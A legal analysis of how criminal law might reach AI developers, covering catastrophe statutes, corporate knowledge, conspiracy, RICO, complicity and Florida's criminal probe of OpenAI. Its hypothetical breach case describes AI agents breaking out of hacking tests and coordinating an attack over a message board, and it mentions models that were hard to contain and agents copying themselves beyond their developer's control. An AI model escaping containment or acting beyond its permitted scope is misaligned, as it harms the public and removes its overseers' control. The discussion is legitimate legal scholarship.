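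The two men also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Castille saw no such doubt, writing that the language "could not be clearer". Pennsylvania's code also requires judges to read its offences according to "the fair import of their terms". Judges in other states could read the same language more narrowly, and some states' statutes are narrower. The *Maine Revised Statutes* require an actual catastrophe, caused by one of the listed means or another such force or substance that is "dangerous to human life and difficult to confine". An AI that escapes its developer is difficult to confine, but calling it a force or substance would strain the wording.

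A developer could again plead a lack of fair notice, as the defendant in *Hughes* did. He worked at an ink factory, spilled some flammable solvent and then tried to light a cigarette, and two firemen died in the fire that followed. He argued that "risk" and "catastrophe" were too vague. The court considered whether the statute was clear as applied to his conduct, and pointed out that his employer had repeatedly warned against smoking. A company that has published warnings about its own models would likewise find it hard to claim that it didn't know they were dangerous. But its argument may still be stronger than the one in *Hughes*, because the danger of smoking near flammable solvent was already familiar.

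In Pennsylvania, an AI model probably fits the catch-all if the prosecutor can prove that it could cause widespread harm. Like reckless endangerment, the offence punishes a decision to take a risk. It therefore avoids what *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) calls a responsibility gap, where developers are hard to blame for an autonomous agent's acts because they cannot predict them. The paper proposes strict liability, which requires no guilty mind, for developers whose systems create systemic risks.

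### Trying the statutes on the test cases

The shooting case could fall under New Jersey's statute, because an attack on a crowd can easily injure five people. As with reckless endangerment, the charge would probably depend on whether the developer had a warning about the particular user.

The breach case is stronger here than under reckless endangerment because Pennsylvania's catastrophe statute covers damage as well as injury, though the damage must be widespread. Nix treated a catastrophe as something like "an extraordinary disaster", and a break-in at one company does not meet that standard. A prosecutor could argue that the agents risked something much worse. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and caused billions of dollars of damage, and Hugging Face also distributes files to many developers. The prosecutor would need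 evidence that the agents might have spread harmful code similarly. In New Jersey, the prosecutor would also have to show a risk to people or buildings, since damage to data does not count.

If she could prove such a risk, the fact that the companies contained the breach would be no defence. ELR's *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985) summarises a Pennsylvania case in which the defendants discharged hazardous waste into an abandoned mine that drained into a major public water supply. The state's Supreme Court upheld their convictions for risking a catastrophe and considered it irrelevant that the government had contained much of the pollution.

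In the training case, these statutes would spare the prosecutor from having to identify a particular person in danger, which Colorado's judges required in the drunk-driving case, because the offence concerns danger to many people. She would still have to prove that the risk was real and substantial. In Pennsylvania, the company could also argue that it was only building a dangerous means, not yet employing it. That argument weakens once staff give the unfinished model real work, such as AI research inside the company. It weakens further if executives publicly call the model safe while hiding their own experts' warnings, much as Karetny covered the cracks with flowerpots.

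But Tyson had measured the pier and could explain how and when it would fall. Staff who think a new model might cause a catastrophe usually cannot explain how it would happen in such detail, and their colleagues may disagree with them. The jury could not agree in the pier case, and jurors would be even less likely to agree in a case about a model.

The statutes also give little guidance to a developer that wants to obey the law. Robinson's *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness* criticises risk offences based on the *Model Penal Code* because they define the guilty mind without defining which risks are forbidden. Section 3302, for example, does not specify what a developer must show before it starts a training run.

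### Canada, England and France

Three foreign offences cover similar ground, with different limits.

| Offence | Conduct | Danger | State of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Criminal Code s. 180 (common nuisance) | An unlawful act, or failure to perform a legal duty | Endangers the public's lives, safety or health, or injures someone | Not stated in the section | 2 years |
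| England and Wales, Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 s. 78 (public nuisance) | Any act, or failure to do something the law requires | Creates a risk of serious harm to the public or a section of it, or obstructs a public right | Intention or recklessness | 10 years |
| France, Penal Code art. 223-1 (endangering others) | Breach of a specific safety duty set by law or regulation | Directly exposes someone to an immediate risk of death or permanent disability | A plainly deliberate breach | 1 year |

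The English offence is the broadest. It is not limited to listed means of causing harm, and "serious harm" includes property damage and even serious inconvenience. To be reckless under English law, a defendant must be aware of a risk that is unreasonable to take, but the risk need not be substantial. It is a defence to prove a reasonable excuse, and a developer would no doubt point to its safeguards and to the benefits of AI. London-based Google DeepMind is the frontier developer most exposed to this law. If its agents disrupted a service that many people rely on, the breach case could qualify without any danger to life. The training case could qualify too, but prosecutors would have to prove that the training itself created a risk to the public.

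In England, public nuisance charges are best known for their use against climate protesters. Krook describes the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who created an AI companion on the chatbot app Replika that encouraged his plan to kill the Queen. Police arrested Chail in December 2021 in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he was carrying a crossbow. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not focus on the app maker's liability.

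In Canada, a conviction for common nuisance requires an unlawful act or a breach of a legal duty. Section 217.1 of the Criminal Code, which Parliament added after an explosion killed 26 coal miners, might supply the duty. It requires anyone who directs other people's work to take reasonable steps to prevent that work from causing bodily harm to anyone. Executives direct the work of training a model, so the section could apply to them if that work endangered the public. It fits the Tumbler Ridge shooting less well, because the deaths arose most directly from a user's actions. The offence does not require actual harm. In *R. v. Thornton* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the common nuisance conviction of a man who had donated blood knowing that he carried HIV, although the Red Cross's screening caught the donation.

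France's offence is the narrowest because it requires both the breach of a specific safety rule and an immediate risk. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but this duty may be too general to count as a specific safety rule. In 2000 France's highest court held that driving at more than 200 kilometres per hour on a motorway was not enough by itself to make the danger immediate. A training run that might produce a dangerous model months later would almost certainly fall outside the offence.

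## Whose knowledge counts: companies, executives and their own warnings

A company has no mind of its own, so a court can convict it of recklessness only by treating some person's state of mind as the company's. Suppose a safety engineer discovers that the barrier around a hacking test leaks. She might start the test anyway, keep quiet while a manager who doesn't know about the leak starts it, or tell a senior executive, who approves the test. Even if it is a crime to run the test knowing about the leak, the company's guilt depends on which of these happened and which rule the court applies.

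### From a person's guilt to the company's

Federal courts use a rule called *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), under which a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court approved this rule in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), after a railroad's assistant traffic manager had given illegal rebates to a favoured shipper. As Just Security recounts, the railroad argued that it should not answer for one employee's crime, and the Court replied that a corporation acts only through its agents. A company can be convicted even if it had forbidden the crime. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld an antitrust conviction of Hilton Hotels, although the purchasing agent who threatened a supplier had disobeyed instructions.

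But reckless endangerment and risking a catastrophe are state crimes, and many states have a narrower rule. Under section 2.07 of the *Model Penal Code*, a company is guilty of most serious offences only if its board or a "high managerial agent" committed, authorised or "recklessly tolerated" the crime. A high managerial agent is someone whose duties are important enough that his conduct can fairly represent company policy. Pennsylvania copied the rule. New York applies it to felonies, but a company there can be guilty of a misdemeanor committed by any employee acting on its behalf, so the lesser grade of reckless endangerment is easier to prove against it.

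English courts used to look for a company's "directing mind and will". In a 1971 case, the supermarket chain Tesco escaped conviction over a misleading price because the judges did not regard a store manager as the company. Slabe explains that a company is now responsible if a senior manager committed the act while using the powers of the job.

| Rule | The engineer starts the test herself | She keeps quiet and an uninformed manager starts it | An executive hears of the leak and approves the test |
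|---|---|---|---|
| Federal courts: any employee | Company guilty | Not guilty, unless the court adds up what employees know | Company guilty |
| Pennsylvania: high managerial agent | Not guilty, unless someone senior recklessly tolerated it | Not guilty | Company guilty |
| England: senior manager | Not guilty | Not guilty | Company guilty |

A developer's chief scientist would probably count as a high managerial agent, but a content reviewer would not. So in the shooting case, a reviewer's opinion that the user was dangerous would not be enough in Pennsylvania. The prosecutor would have to show that someone senior heard about that opinion and let the company keep serving him.

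### Adding up what employees know

The middle column of the table is the most troubling, because a large company can divide its work so that nobody sees the whole danger. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the required reports. The appeals court held that if three employees know different parts of such a requirement, "the bank knows them all". Few courts outside its region have adopted this doctrine of collective knowledge, according to *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021) by Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa.

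The doctrine seems to fit the breach case, where, by OpenAI's account, one team saw early signs of trouble that leaders did not understand. Their combined knowledge might amount to an understanding that the tests were dangerous. But recklessness also requires conscious disregard, and combining what different people knew does not show that any of them weighed the risk and went ahead. In *Bank of New England*, prosecutors also had to prove wilfulness, and the court relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. A prosecutor would have a stronger case against an AI company with evidence that a leader received the warning or made sure that such warnings never reached him.

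### Executives who did nothing themselves

In two cases, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of executives who had neither carried out nor ordered the violations. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that repackaged drugs and sold them by mail. It shipped some that were mislabelled or too weak, and a jury convicted Dotterweich but acquitted the company. The Court upheld his conviction in 1943 by five votes to four. The majority accepted that the law could punish someone who was "otherwise innocent" but stood "in responsible relation to a public danger".

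John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rats in the company's Philadelphia warehouse and later in its Baltimore warehouse, and wrote to him about both. Park said he had passed the problem to subordinates he trusted. The inspectors returned to Baltimore and still found signs of rodents. Park was convicted and fined $250. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1975, holding that executives in his position must look for violations, correct them and put measures in place to prevent them. An executive who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence.

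The small fine helps explain why this doctrine does not extend to most crimes. The food and drug law made it an offence to ship adulterated goods and did not specify a state of mind. Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined crimes without fault to public welfare and regulatory offences with modest penalties, and that it presumes fault is required where the punishment and stigma are severe. Reckless endangerment requires recklessness, so a prosecutor cannot use *Park* to convict an AI executive who was unaware of the risk. The doctrine would matter more if Congress passed an AI safety law modelled on the food and drug law, for example one that made it an offence to test certain models without adequate containment.

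Executives remain responsible for their own decisions. The two men who controlled the Philadelphia pier faced charges because they chose to keep the nightclub open. An AI executive who personally approves a test or a release is in the same position. Florida's civil suit also names Sam Altman personally, though civil suits follow different rules from criminal cases.

### When the AI acts

All these rules begin with a human being, so they still work when people use software to carry out a crime they have planned. Diamantis describes poster sellers on Amazon who agreed to fix prices and programmed their algorithms to do it. Prosecutors had no trouble charging the sellers, because they had made the agreement themselves. The rules work badly when software does harm that nobody intended or foresaw. In 2015 a robot at a Michigan car-parts plant entered an area where it should not have been and killed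 a worker, Wanda Holbrook. Her husband could not sue anyone simply for killing her, so he had to search for an earlier careless act by one of five robotics companies.

Diamantis's remedy is to treat an algorithm's conduct as the company's own whenever the company has substantial control over the algorithm and seeks substantial benefits from it. Control includes being able to design, monitor, modify and switch it off. He chose these two conditions because they are the usual justification for holding employers responsible for employees. He addresses the proposal mainly to judges, who created the existing rule. In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), he presents the algorithm as an employee, with the company liable as it would be for a human worker.

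OpenAI would probably meet both conditions in the breach case, because it built the agents, ran the tests and wanted the results. The answer would be less clear if an agent copied itself to outside computers and the company could no longer stop it. Diamantis accepts that his test would help little with a system that runs under nobody's control and for nobody's benefit. His proposal would therefore be weakest after the kind of escape that people worried about extinction fear most, although a prosecutor could still base a case on the decisions that let the system out.

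Even if a court attributes the act to the company, prosecutors must still prove a guilty mind. In Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Diamantis warned that the law "has nothing to say" when automated systems do the thinking behind corporate misconduct. He proposed that courts infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, whether humans or algorithms carried it out. Under this approach, a company whose AI agents broke out of tests five times would look more culpable than one whose agents did so once.

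Ramakrishnan, writing about civil liability, is less concerned that a model lacks a mind, because he thinks an AI agent that pursues goals can have intentions in the sense that matters to the law. He objects instead that judging the model's conduct can distract from the developer's. He imagines a user who shows signs of being suicidal to one chatbot and, a week later, asks another chatbot from the same company about tall buildings nearby. Neither model did anything clearly wrong given the information it had. The proper question is whether the company should have monitored both conversations and connected them. This is the same problem of collective knowledge, except that the information is split between models rather than bank clerks.

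Slabe has three objections to Diamantis. First, *respondeat superior* ignores the quality of the company's precautions. Second, a pattern of harmful conduct may be hard to prove, because investigating AI systems is complex and expensive. Third, a prosecutor would still have to fit an AI's behaviour to the elements of a crime written for humans. The first objection is only partly fair, because Diamantis also considers *respondeat superior* a poor measure of corporate fault and wants to pair his rule with a better measure. The second is stronger, especially for a catastrophe, which may happen before any pattern emerges.

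Slabe instead proposes a new offence, modelled on a 2023 British law that punishes large organisations for failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the AI from causing, materially assisting or encouraging such harm.

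This offence would make the breach case much easier to prosecute, if its threshold covered damage to computers. Prosecutors would not have to prove what an AI intended or which executive knew what. The shooting case could also qualify if the court accepted that the chatbot's help had caused the deaths. But the offence requires harm, so it would not reach the training case, whereas existing endangerment laws, despite their difficulties, apply before anyone is hurt.

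### Warnings in the company's own words

Prosecutors usually have to reconstruct what executives knew from private emails, but AI executives have described their fears in public. In 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei said in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A court would normally let a jury hear such statements as evidence against the people who made them, and often against their companies.

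The warnings would prove that the executives who gave them did not think the danger absurd. A company would struggle to dismiss extinction as science fiction after its chief executive had signed the warning about it. But recklessness concerns the risk created by particular conduct, and Amodei's 25% estimate of disaster covered the whole technology, including systems that other companies may build. He could believe that the chance of disaster is 25% if Anthropic keeps working and 26% if it stops, and so think that his company makes the world slightly safer. A jury might find that belief self-serving, but it could not treat the 25% as an admission about one training run.

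Warnings from other people show what executives had been told, which is different from what they believed. Forbes Australia reported that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, so this was not an admission by that company. A prosecutor could call him as an expert on the danger, though the defence could call experts who disagree. The prosecutor could instead use his speech to show that executives had heard a serious warning from someone they respected.

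Employees' letters come from inside the companies but are often just as general. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signing it suggests concern about the speed of the whole industry, but does not show that a signatory thought a particular model was unsafe or told a manager so.

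Published safety reports are more useful to a prosecutor because they describe particular models. OpenAI's June 2026 report on biological threats is evidence of both the danger and the company's awareness of it. Lawyers already use such publications in civil cases. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* discusses an insurer's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT's legal advice. It argues that OpenAI's own research on why models confidently state falsehoods shows that the harm was foreseeable. Foreseeability is enough for negligence, but to prove recklessness, the prosecutor would need to show that the people who approved the release knew the report's findings and understood that serious danger remained after the safeguards.

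On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some of those models had been hard to contain or control in tests. A news report of what unnamed employees think would not prove these claims in court, but a prosecutor could use it to decide whom to question and which test results to demand. The companies' response would matter as much as the employees' fears. Holding the models back would show that the warnings had worked, but releasing one without fixing the problem, or giving it important internal work that the same tests suggest is unsafe, would make the warnings evidence of disregard. Anthropic itself said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

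The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, has made the kind of allegation that would most help a prosecutor. According to Ramakrishnan's account of the complaints against OpenAI, plaintiffs allege that Altman brought forward the release of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week and personally overruled staff who wanted more time for testing. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed. If the plaintiffs are right, Altman was warned about a specific product and rejected an available precaution. Just Security likewise suggests that general awareness of misuse would probably not be enough for a conviction, but that repeated, credible warnings of a specific danger might be if the developer refuses to adopt feasible safeguards.

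### Does a warning show care?

Defence lawyers would use most of this evidence in the company's favour. A company that warns the public, asks for regulation and pays hundreds of people to find dangers in its products seems to be taking the risk seriously rather than disregarding it. Just Security advises developers that their best protection is to show that they are committed to risk assessment and transparency. A jury may well sympathise with executives who said uncomfortable things that their competitors kept to themselves.

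The argument is limited because warning of a danger does not reduce it. A driver who shouts out of the window that his brakes may fail still knows they are dangerous and has not repaired them. A company's defence therefore depends on whether its spending reduced the risk in question. A large safety team that studies biased answers would be no defence to a charge about a leaky hacking test. The company would have an excellent defence if its researchers had found the leak and persuaded it to delay the test until the leak was closed, even if the repair later failed in a way that nobody had expected.

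### The reward for not looking

If knowing about a risk makes a company guilty, the company may prefer not to learn about it. Ramakrishnan makes this argument about civil liability under tort law. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid bad news about their products, and lawsuits give them more. A developer that investigates a risk can use that work to show it took reasonable care, but it also creates documents that help plaintiffs prove what caused their injuries. The same documents may show that the developer knew about the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals have similar incentives, but regulators can require them to test or disclose. Ramakrishnan finds the problem especially serious in AI because society relies on a few companies to discover the dangers, and no comparable regulator requires them to look.

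He thinks removing the need to prove fault would not solve this. He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If a criminal uses the published model in a cyberattack, victims may never prove which model the attacker used, whereas a model that runs on the developer's own servers leaves logs. A company liable for every harm traced to it, however careful it was, has a reason to choose the release that is harder to trace. Under negligence law, it must also consider that a jury may find the riskier release careless.

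His article does not apply the argument to crimes, and only part of the argument carries over. The part about causation matters less for reckless endangerment and risking a catastrophe, because neither requires a completed injury, but the part about knowledge matters more. A company that should have tested its model and did not can be negligent, so ignorance is a poor defence in a civil case, whereas real ignorance is a complete defence to recklessness. Test results can also supply the proof of danger that prosecutors would otherwise lack. A developer that measures its model's ability to make weapons may therefore create evidence both of the danger and of its executives' knowledge of it, and those executives could go to prison.

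The doctrine of wilful blindness partly addresses executives who avoid learning about a danger, because it treats people as knowing a fact if they believe it is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. Recklessness can be even easier to establish, since someone who cancels a decisive test knowing that a model might be dangerous is already aware of a risk. The extinction statements could help a prosecutor most here. An executive who signed one would struggle to argue that he never thought to check, although the statements do not prove that anyone knew a particular model was dangerous.

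The doctrine works less well when a company avoids knowledge in less obvious ways. It can ask vague questions, hold sensitive discussions without taking notes, or have its lawyers commission the risk assessments so that it can try to keep them confidential, and none of this need look like a decision to remain ignorant. For civil liability, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that harm someone after failing to investigate the danger, disclose it, or employ independent evaluators. He concludes that liability alone cannot fix the problem and that the law must require developers to investigate their risks, with outsiders checking that they do. Such a duty is at least as necessary in criminal law, because without one the developer that looks hardest for danger gives prosecutors the most evidence against itself.

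## Conspiracy, complicity and racketeering

Many people take part in the decision to train or release a frontier model, and prosecutors have two general ways to charge people who act together. Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and it is punishable even if nobody carries out the plan. Under complicity, also called aiding and abetting, a person who helps or encourages someone else's crime is guilty of that crime.

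To prove conspiracy, prosecutors must usually show that at least two people agreed that one or more of them would commit a crime, that they intended the crime to happen, and that one of them took a step towards it. This step, called an overt act, can be as innocent as renting a car, and some statutes, including several federal ones, don't require it. The agreement can be unspoken. Federal prosecutors can charge employees of the same company with conspiring with each other.

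However, the parties to a criminal agreement must be people. In the breach case, hundreds of AI agents used a message board to coordinate their attack, but there was no conspiracy to commit the break-in unless humans at the company planned it.

Conspiracy looks more promising in the training case because the crime is complete before anyone is hurt. Board minutes could also prove an agreement, but only an agreement to train a model.

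### Agreeing to take a risk

Colorado convicted Aaron Palmer, who had fired a gun at several people, of crimes including conspiracy to commit reckless manslaughter. An appeal court upheld the conspiracy conviction, reasoning that two people can agree to go ahead with something they know may kill someone. The Supreme Court of Colorado overturned it in *Palmer v. People* (1998). The court held that nobody can conspire to commit reckless manslaughter, because a conspirator must intend the crime's result and someone who kills recklessly does not intend a death.

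AI executives who approve a risky training run are in a similar position, because they agree to build a model and hope that nobody dies. A prosecutor could reply that reckless endangerment, unlike manslaughter, requires only that people be put in danger. Executives who understand the danger have arguably agreed to create it, like two drivers who agree to race down a crowded street. This argument is better than the one that failed in *Palmer*, but it probably fails under the same definition, because the drivers want to win, the executives want a stronger model, and the danger is a side effect for both.

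The court in *Palmer* relied partly on the wording of Colorado's criminal code, so judges elsewhere could decide differently. But it also cited a Connecticut decision and a standard criminal law textbook that reach the same conclusion. A prosecutor who wants to charge a developer with conspiracy therefore needs to find something unlawful that the executives intended.

### Acts injurious to the public health

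California has no general crime of reckless endangerment, but its conspiracy law is unusually broad. Section 182(a)(5) of the state's Penal Code makes it a crime for two or more people to conspire to commit any act "injurious to the public health" or to public morals. The act itself does not have to be a crime when one person does it alone. If training a dangerous model injures the public health, then executives who agree to do it might be guilty of conspiracy even though no statute forbids the training.

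The US Supreme Court considered almost identical words in *Musser v. Utah* (1948). Utah had convicted members of a polygamous religious group of conspiring to commit acts injurious to public morals, by practising plural marriage and urging others to do so. The justices worried that the statute allowed a conviction for agreeing to do almost anything a judge and jury happened to dislike. They sent the case back so that Utah's courts could decide whether the words had a narrower meaning. In 1950 Utah's Supreme Court found none and set the convictions aside.

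In the same year, California's Supreme Court upheld a neighbouring part of the California statute, on obstructing justice, by reading it to cover only offences that the law already recognised. If judges read the public health clause in the same way, it would cover only acts that health laws already forbid, and no health law forbids training an AI model. The words "public health" also suggest disease, food and medicine, so the clause might cover a model that teaches people to make a pathogen but is unlikely to cover one that may escape its developer's control. Even on a generous reading, the prosecutor would have to prove that the training was injurious in itself and that the executives intended the injurious act, so the clause would be a weak basis for the first prosecution of its kind.

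### Agreeing to deceive

Executives who risk a catastrophe without intending one may still intend to lie about the risk, and prosecutors can bring several federal charges against people who agree to deceive. Section 371 of the federal criminal code punishes conspiracy to defraud the United States with up to five years in prison. It covers agreements to obstruct a federal agency's lawful work by dishonest means, even if the government loses no money. In 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing under this section because two Boeing pilots had misled the aviation regulator about the 737 MAX airliner.

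An AI company could face the same charge if its managers agreed to give falsified test results to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. Silence would usually not be enough, because it is rarely fraud unless the law requires disclosure.

Mail and wire fraud carry up to 20 years in prison. They require a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements that matter to the victim, so they cover lies to customers and investors. They don't cover a scheme that only misleads a regulator, because the Supreme Court does not consider the power to regulate a form of property. If executives told subscribers that a model had passed safety tests that they knew it had failed, a prosecutor would have a conventional fraud case. A hopeful forecast would not be fraud if the executives believed it.

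This has an odd consequence for the training case. Suppose one company tells everybody that its next model might kill them and trains it anyway, while another trains a safer model but lies about a minor test. Only the second commits fraud, although the first creates the greater danger.

### Racketeering and the tobacco companies

In 1970 Congress passed the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, known as RICO, mainly to break up the Mafia. It forbids people to run an organisation or informal group through a pattern of crimes from a long list. A pattern requires at least two related crimes that amount to continuing criminal activity. The list includes bribery, murder and fraud by mail or wire, but not reckless endangerment. Agreeing to take part in such a scheme is also an offence, and prosecutors need not prove an overt act. The maximum sentence is usually 20 years in prison.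 The government can also sue for an injunction, and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses if the scheme damaged their business or property.

In 1999 the US government brought a civil RICO suit, *United States v. Philip Morris*, against the leading cigarette makers and two of their trade organisations. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in 2006 after a trial without a jury. She traced the scheme to December 1953, when tobacco executives met in New York to plan a response to research linking smoking with cancer. For decades afterwards the companies jointly funded research and publicity meant to sustain doubt about that link. They denied that smoking caused disease, that nicotine was addictive and that they marketed to teenagers, and she found that they knew these denials were false.

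The companies' own files were central to that finding. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote that the company was in the business of selling "an addictive drug". In 1994 its chief executive and six others told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009, though it dismissed the trade organisations from the case. The court doubted that a judge could infer a company's intent to deceive by combining what different employees knew, but it found enough evidence that individual executives had that intent.

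The government had sought $280 billion of the companies' past profits, but the appeals court refused in 2005 because RICO lets judges "prevent and restrain" future violations and does not let them take away the gains from old ones. For the same reason, Kessler would not order the companies to pay for a national programme to help people stop smoking. She did forbid further false statements and labels such as "light" and "low tar", and she ordered the companies to publish corrections and keep their internal documents open to the public. The corrections first appeared in newspapers and on television in 2017, eighteen years after the suit began, and the companies still sell cigarettes. A similar victory over an AI developer could force it to tell the truth about its models, but probably could not force it to stop training them.

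### Prison for opioid executives

Executives at Insys Therapeutics, an Arizona drug company, faced criminal charges under RICO. Insys sold Subsys, a spray containing the powerful opioid fentanyl, which regulators had approved for severe pain in cancer patients already used to opioids. The company bribed doctors to prescribe it, disguising the bribes as fees for educational talks that were often shams. Insys employees also phoned insurers, pretended to be calling from doctors' offices and lied about patients' diagnoses so the insurers would pay.

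In 2019 a federal jury in Boston convicted the founder, John Kapoor, and four colleagues of racketeering conspiracy. The former chief executive and the former head of sales had pleaded guilty and testified against them. Kapoor received five and a half years in prison, and the other four received between a year and a day and 33 months. The trial judge set aside part of the verdict, saying prosecutors had not proved that the defendants intended doctors to prescribe the drug to people who did not need it. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions and restored most of what the judge had set aside.

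It was enough for prosecutors to prove that Kapoor and his colleagues had agreed to bribe doctors and cheat insurers. They did not have to prove that he wanted anyone to overdose, though the harm to patients made the crimes worse. *Palmer* does not prevent a case like this one. But prosecutors could bring it only because the executives had committed ordinary crimes in the course of endangering patients, and an AI company can create a dangerous model without bribing or cheating anyone.

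### Climate suits and the missing lie

Opponents of the oil industry have tried to repeat the tobacco case, but by early 2026 no court had found an oil company liable for racketeering over climate change. In November 2022 a group of Puerto Rican towns brought a civil RICO suit against Exxon Mobil, Shell and other companies, alleging that they had deceived the public about climate change and so contributed to the damage from the hurricanes of 2017. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed the suit because the towns had waited too long. Plaintiffs have four years to sue from when they knew or should have known of their injury, and much of the evidence of deception had been public for years. Hoboken added a claim under New Jersey's racketeering law to its climate suit in 2023.

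The limitation period would matter less in a suit over a recent AI model. A larger difference is that tobacco companies publicly denied dangers that their own scientists had described, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies have publicly said that their technology might cause extinction. A plaintiff would therefore struggle to show that the companies had conspired to hide that risk. A plaintiff could more easily challenge a narrower claim, such as a company's statement that a particular safeguard works when its own tests show that it fails. Florida's civil suit against OpenAI includes allegations of this sort. To prove racketeering, the plaintiff would still have to show that the company lied repeatedly and deliberately to get money or property.

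### What an accomplice must intend

Complicity fits the shooting case better than conspiracy because it does not require an agreement. It can also extend to reckless and negligent crimes. The Colorado court noted in *Palmer* that a person can be an accomplice to a negligent killing, because he only has to intend to help with the other person's conduct, not to cause the death. In *Grissom v. The People of the State of Colorado*, the same court accepted complicity in reckless manslaughter where the two people had joined in a common criminal enterprise. So a cloud company that knowingly supplied computing power for a criminally reckless training run might be an accomplice to it. But the prosecutor would first have to prove that the training run was a crime.

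The gunman in the shooting case commits intentional murder, and an accomplice to that crime usually has to want it to succeed. *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (Sheppard, 2026) discusses a 1967 California case about a man named Lauria, who ran a telephone answering service. He knew that some of his customers were prostitutes, but he charged them the same as everyone else. The court held that his knowledge did not make him part of their crimes, since he had no stake in them. Sheppard thinks AI developers would have the same defence. But prostitution is a misdemeanour, and the judges in *Lauria* left open whether knowledge alone might be enough for a serious felony. They suggested that an answering service that knowingly helped kidnappers collect a ransom might be guilty. A developer that knew a particular user was planning a massacre would be closer to the kidnappers' answering service than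 to Lauria.

Federal prosecutors had the same difficulty with FedEx. As Just Security recounts, they charged it in 2014 with conspiring to distribute drugs, alleging that it kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. They dropped the case four days into the trial. They did much better against Backpage, a website full of prostitution ads. Its staff rewrote the ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and three more were convicted at trial. Just Security draws three signs of criminal intent from these cases: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had shaped its business around them.

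OpenAI offers the same service to everyone and did not design ChatGPT to attract killers. The chatbot's answers to a gunman could be very detailed, but that detail is weaker evidence of intent than it was against Backpage, where employees chose the words themselves. If nobody at OpenAI saw the conversation, the answers are little evidence of what anyone there wanted.

### Two Supreme Court decisions

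Two recent unanimous decisions of the US Supreme Court make this kind of claim harder. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding the group by letting its supporters use their platforms and recommending its videos through their algorithms. The Court rejected the claim. It required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and found that the companies had treated the terrorists like any other users and had no close tie to the attack.

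In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government accused American gun makers of aiding dealers who sold to cartel traffickers. It said the makers knew that some dealers broke the law but kept supplying the trade, and designed some guns to appeal to cartel members. The Court held that these allegations showed indifference at most, since Mexico had not shown that the makers wanted the illegal sales to happen or had helped with any particular one. It contrasted the gun makers with a drug company whose conspiracy conviction it had upheld in 1943. The company had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than he could lawfully use and encouraged him with discounts for bulk orders.

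Both were civil cases under federal statutes, so they don't bind a state court applying its own criminal law. But the justices borrowed their test from criminal law, and state judges will probably find the reasoning persuasive. That test protects a developer that knows only that some of its users will be violent. A lawyer for the victims could still distinguish a chatbot from a social network. Twitter passed on what terrorists had written, whereas a chatbot composes new advice in answer to a killer's questions, which may connect the company more directly with a particular crime. The chatbot's help is more substantial, but the company still lacks the required intention.

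### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

Florida is now testing these limits with an investigation of OpenAI. On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. According to Central Florida Public Media's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026), the accused, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT how many victims it takes to get into the media and when the student union would be busiest. His last question was about the safety on his shotgun. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers available across the internet and did not encourage anything illegal.

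Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI on April 21, 2026 (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*). His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, relies on Florida law under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". His office later expanded the investigation to include the killings of two University of South Florida students, because the suspect in that case had also consulted ChatGPT.

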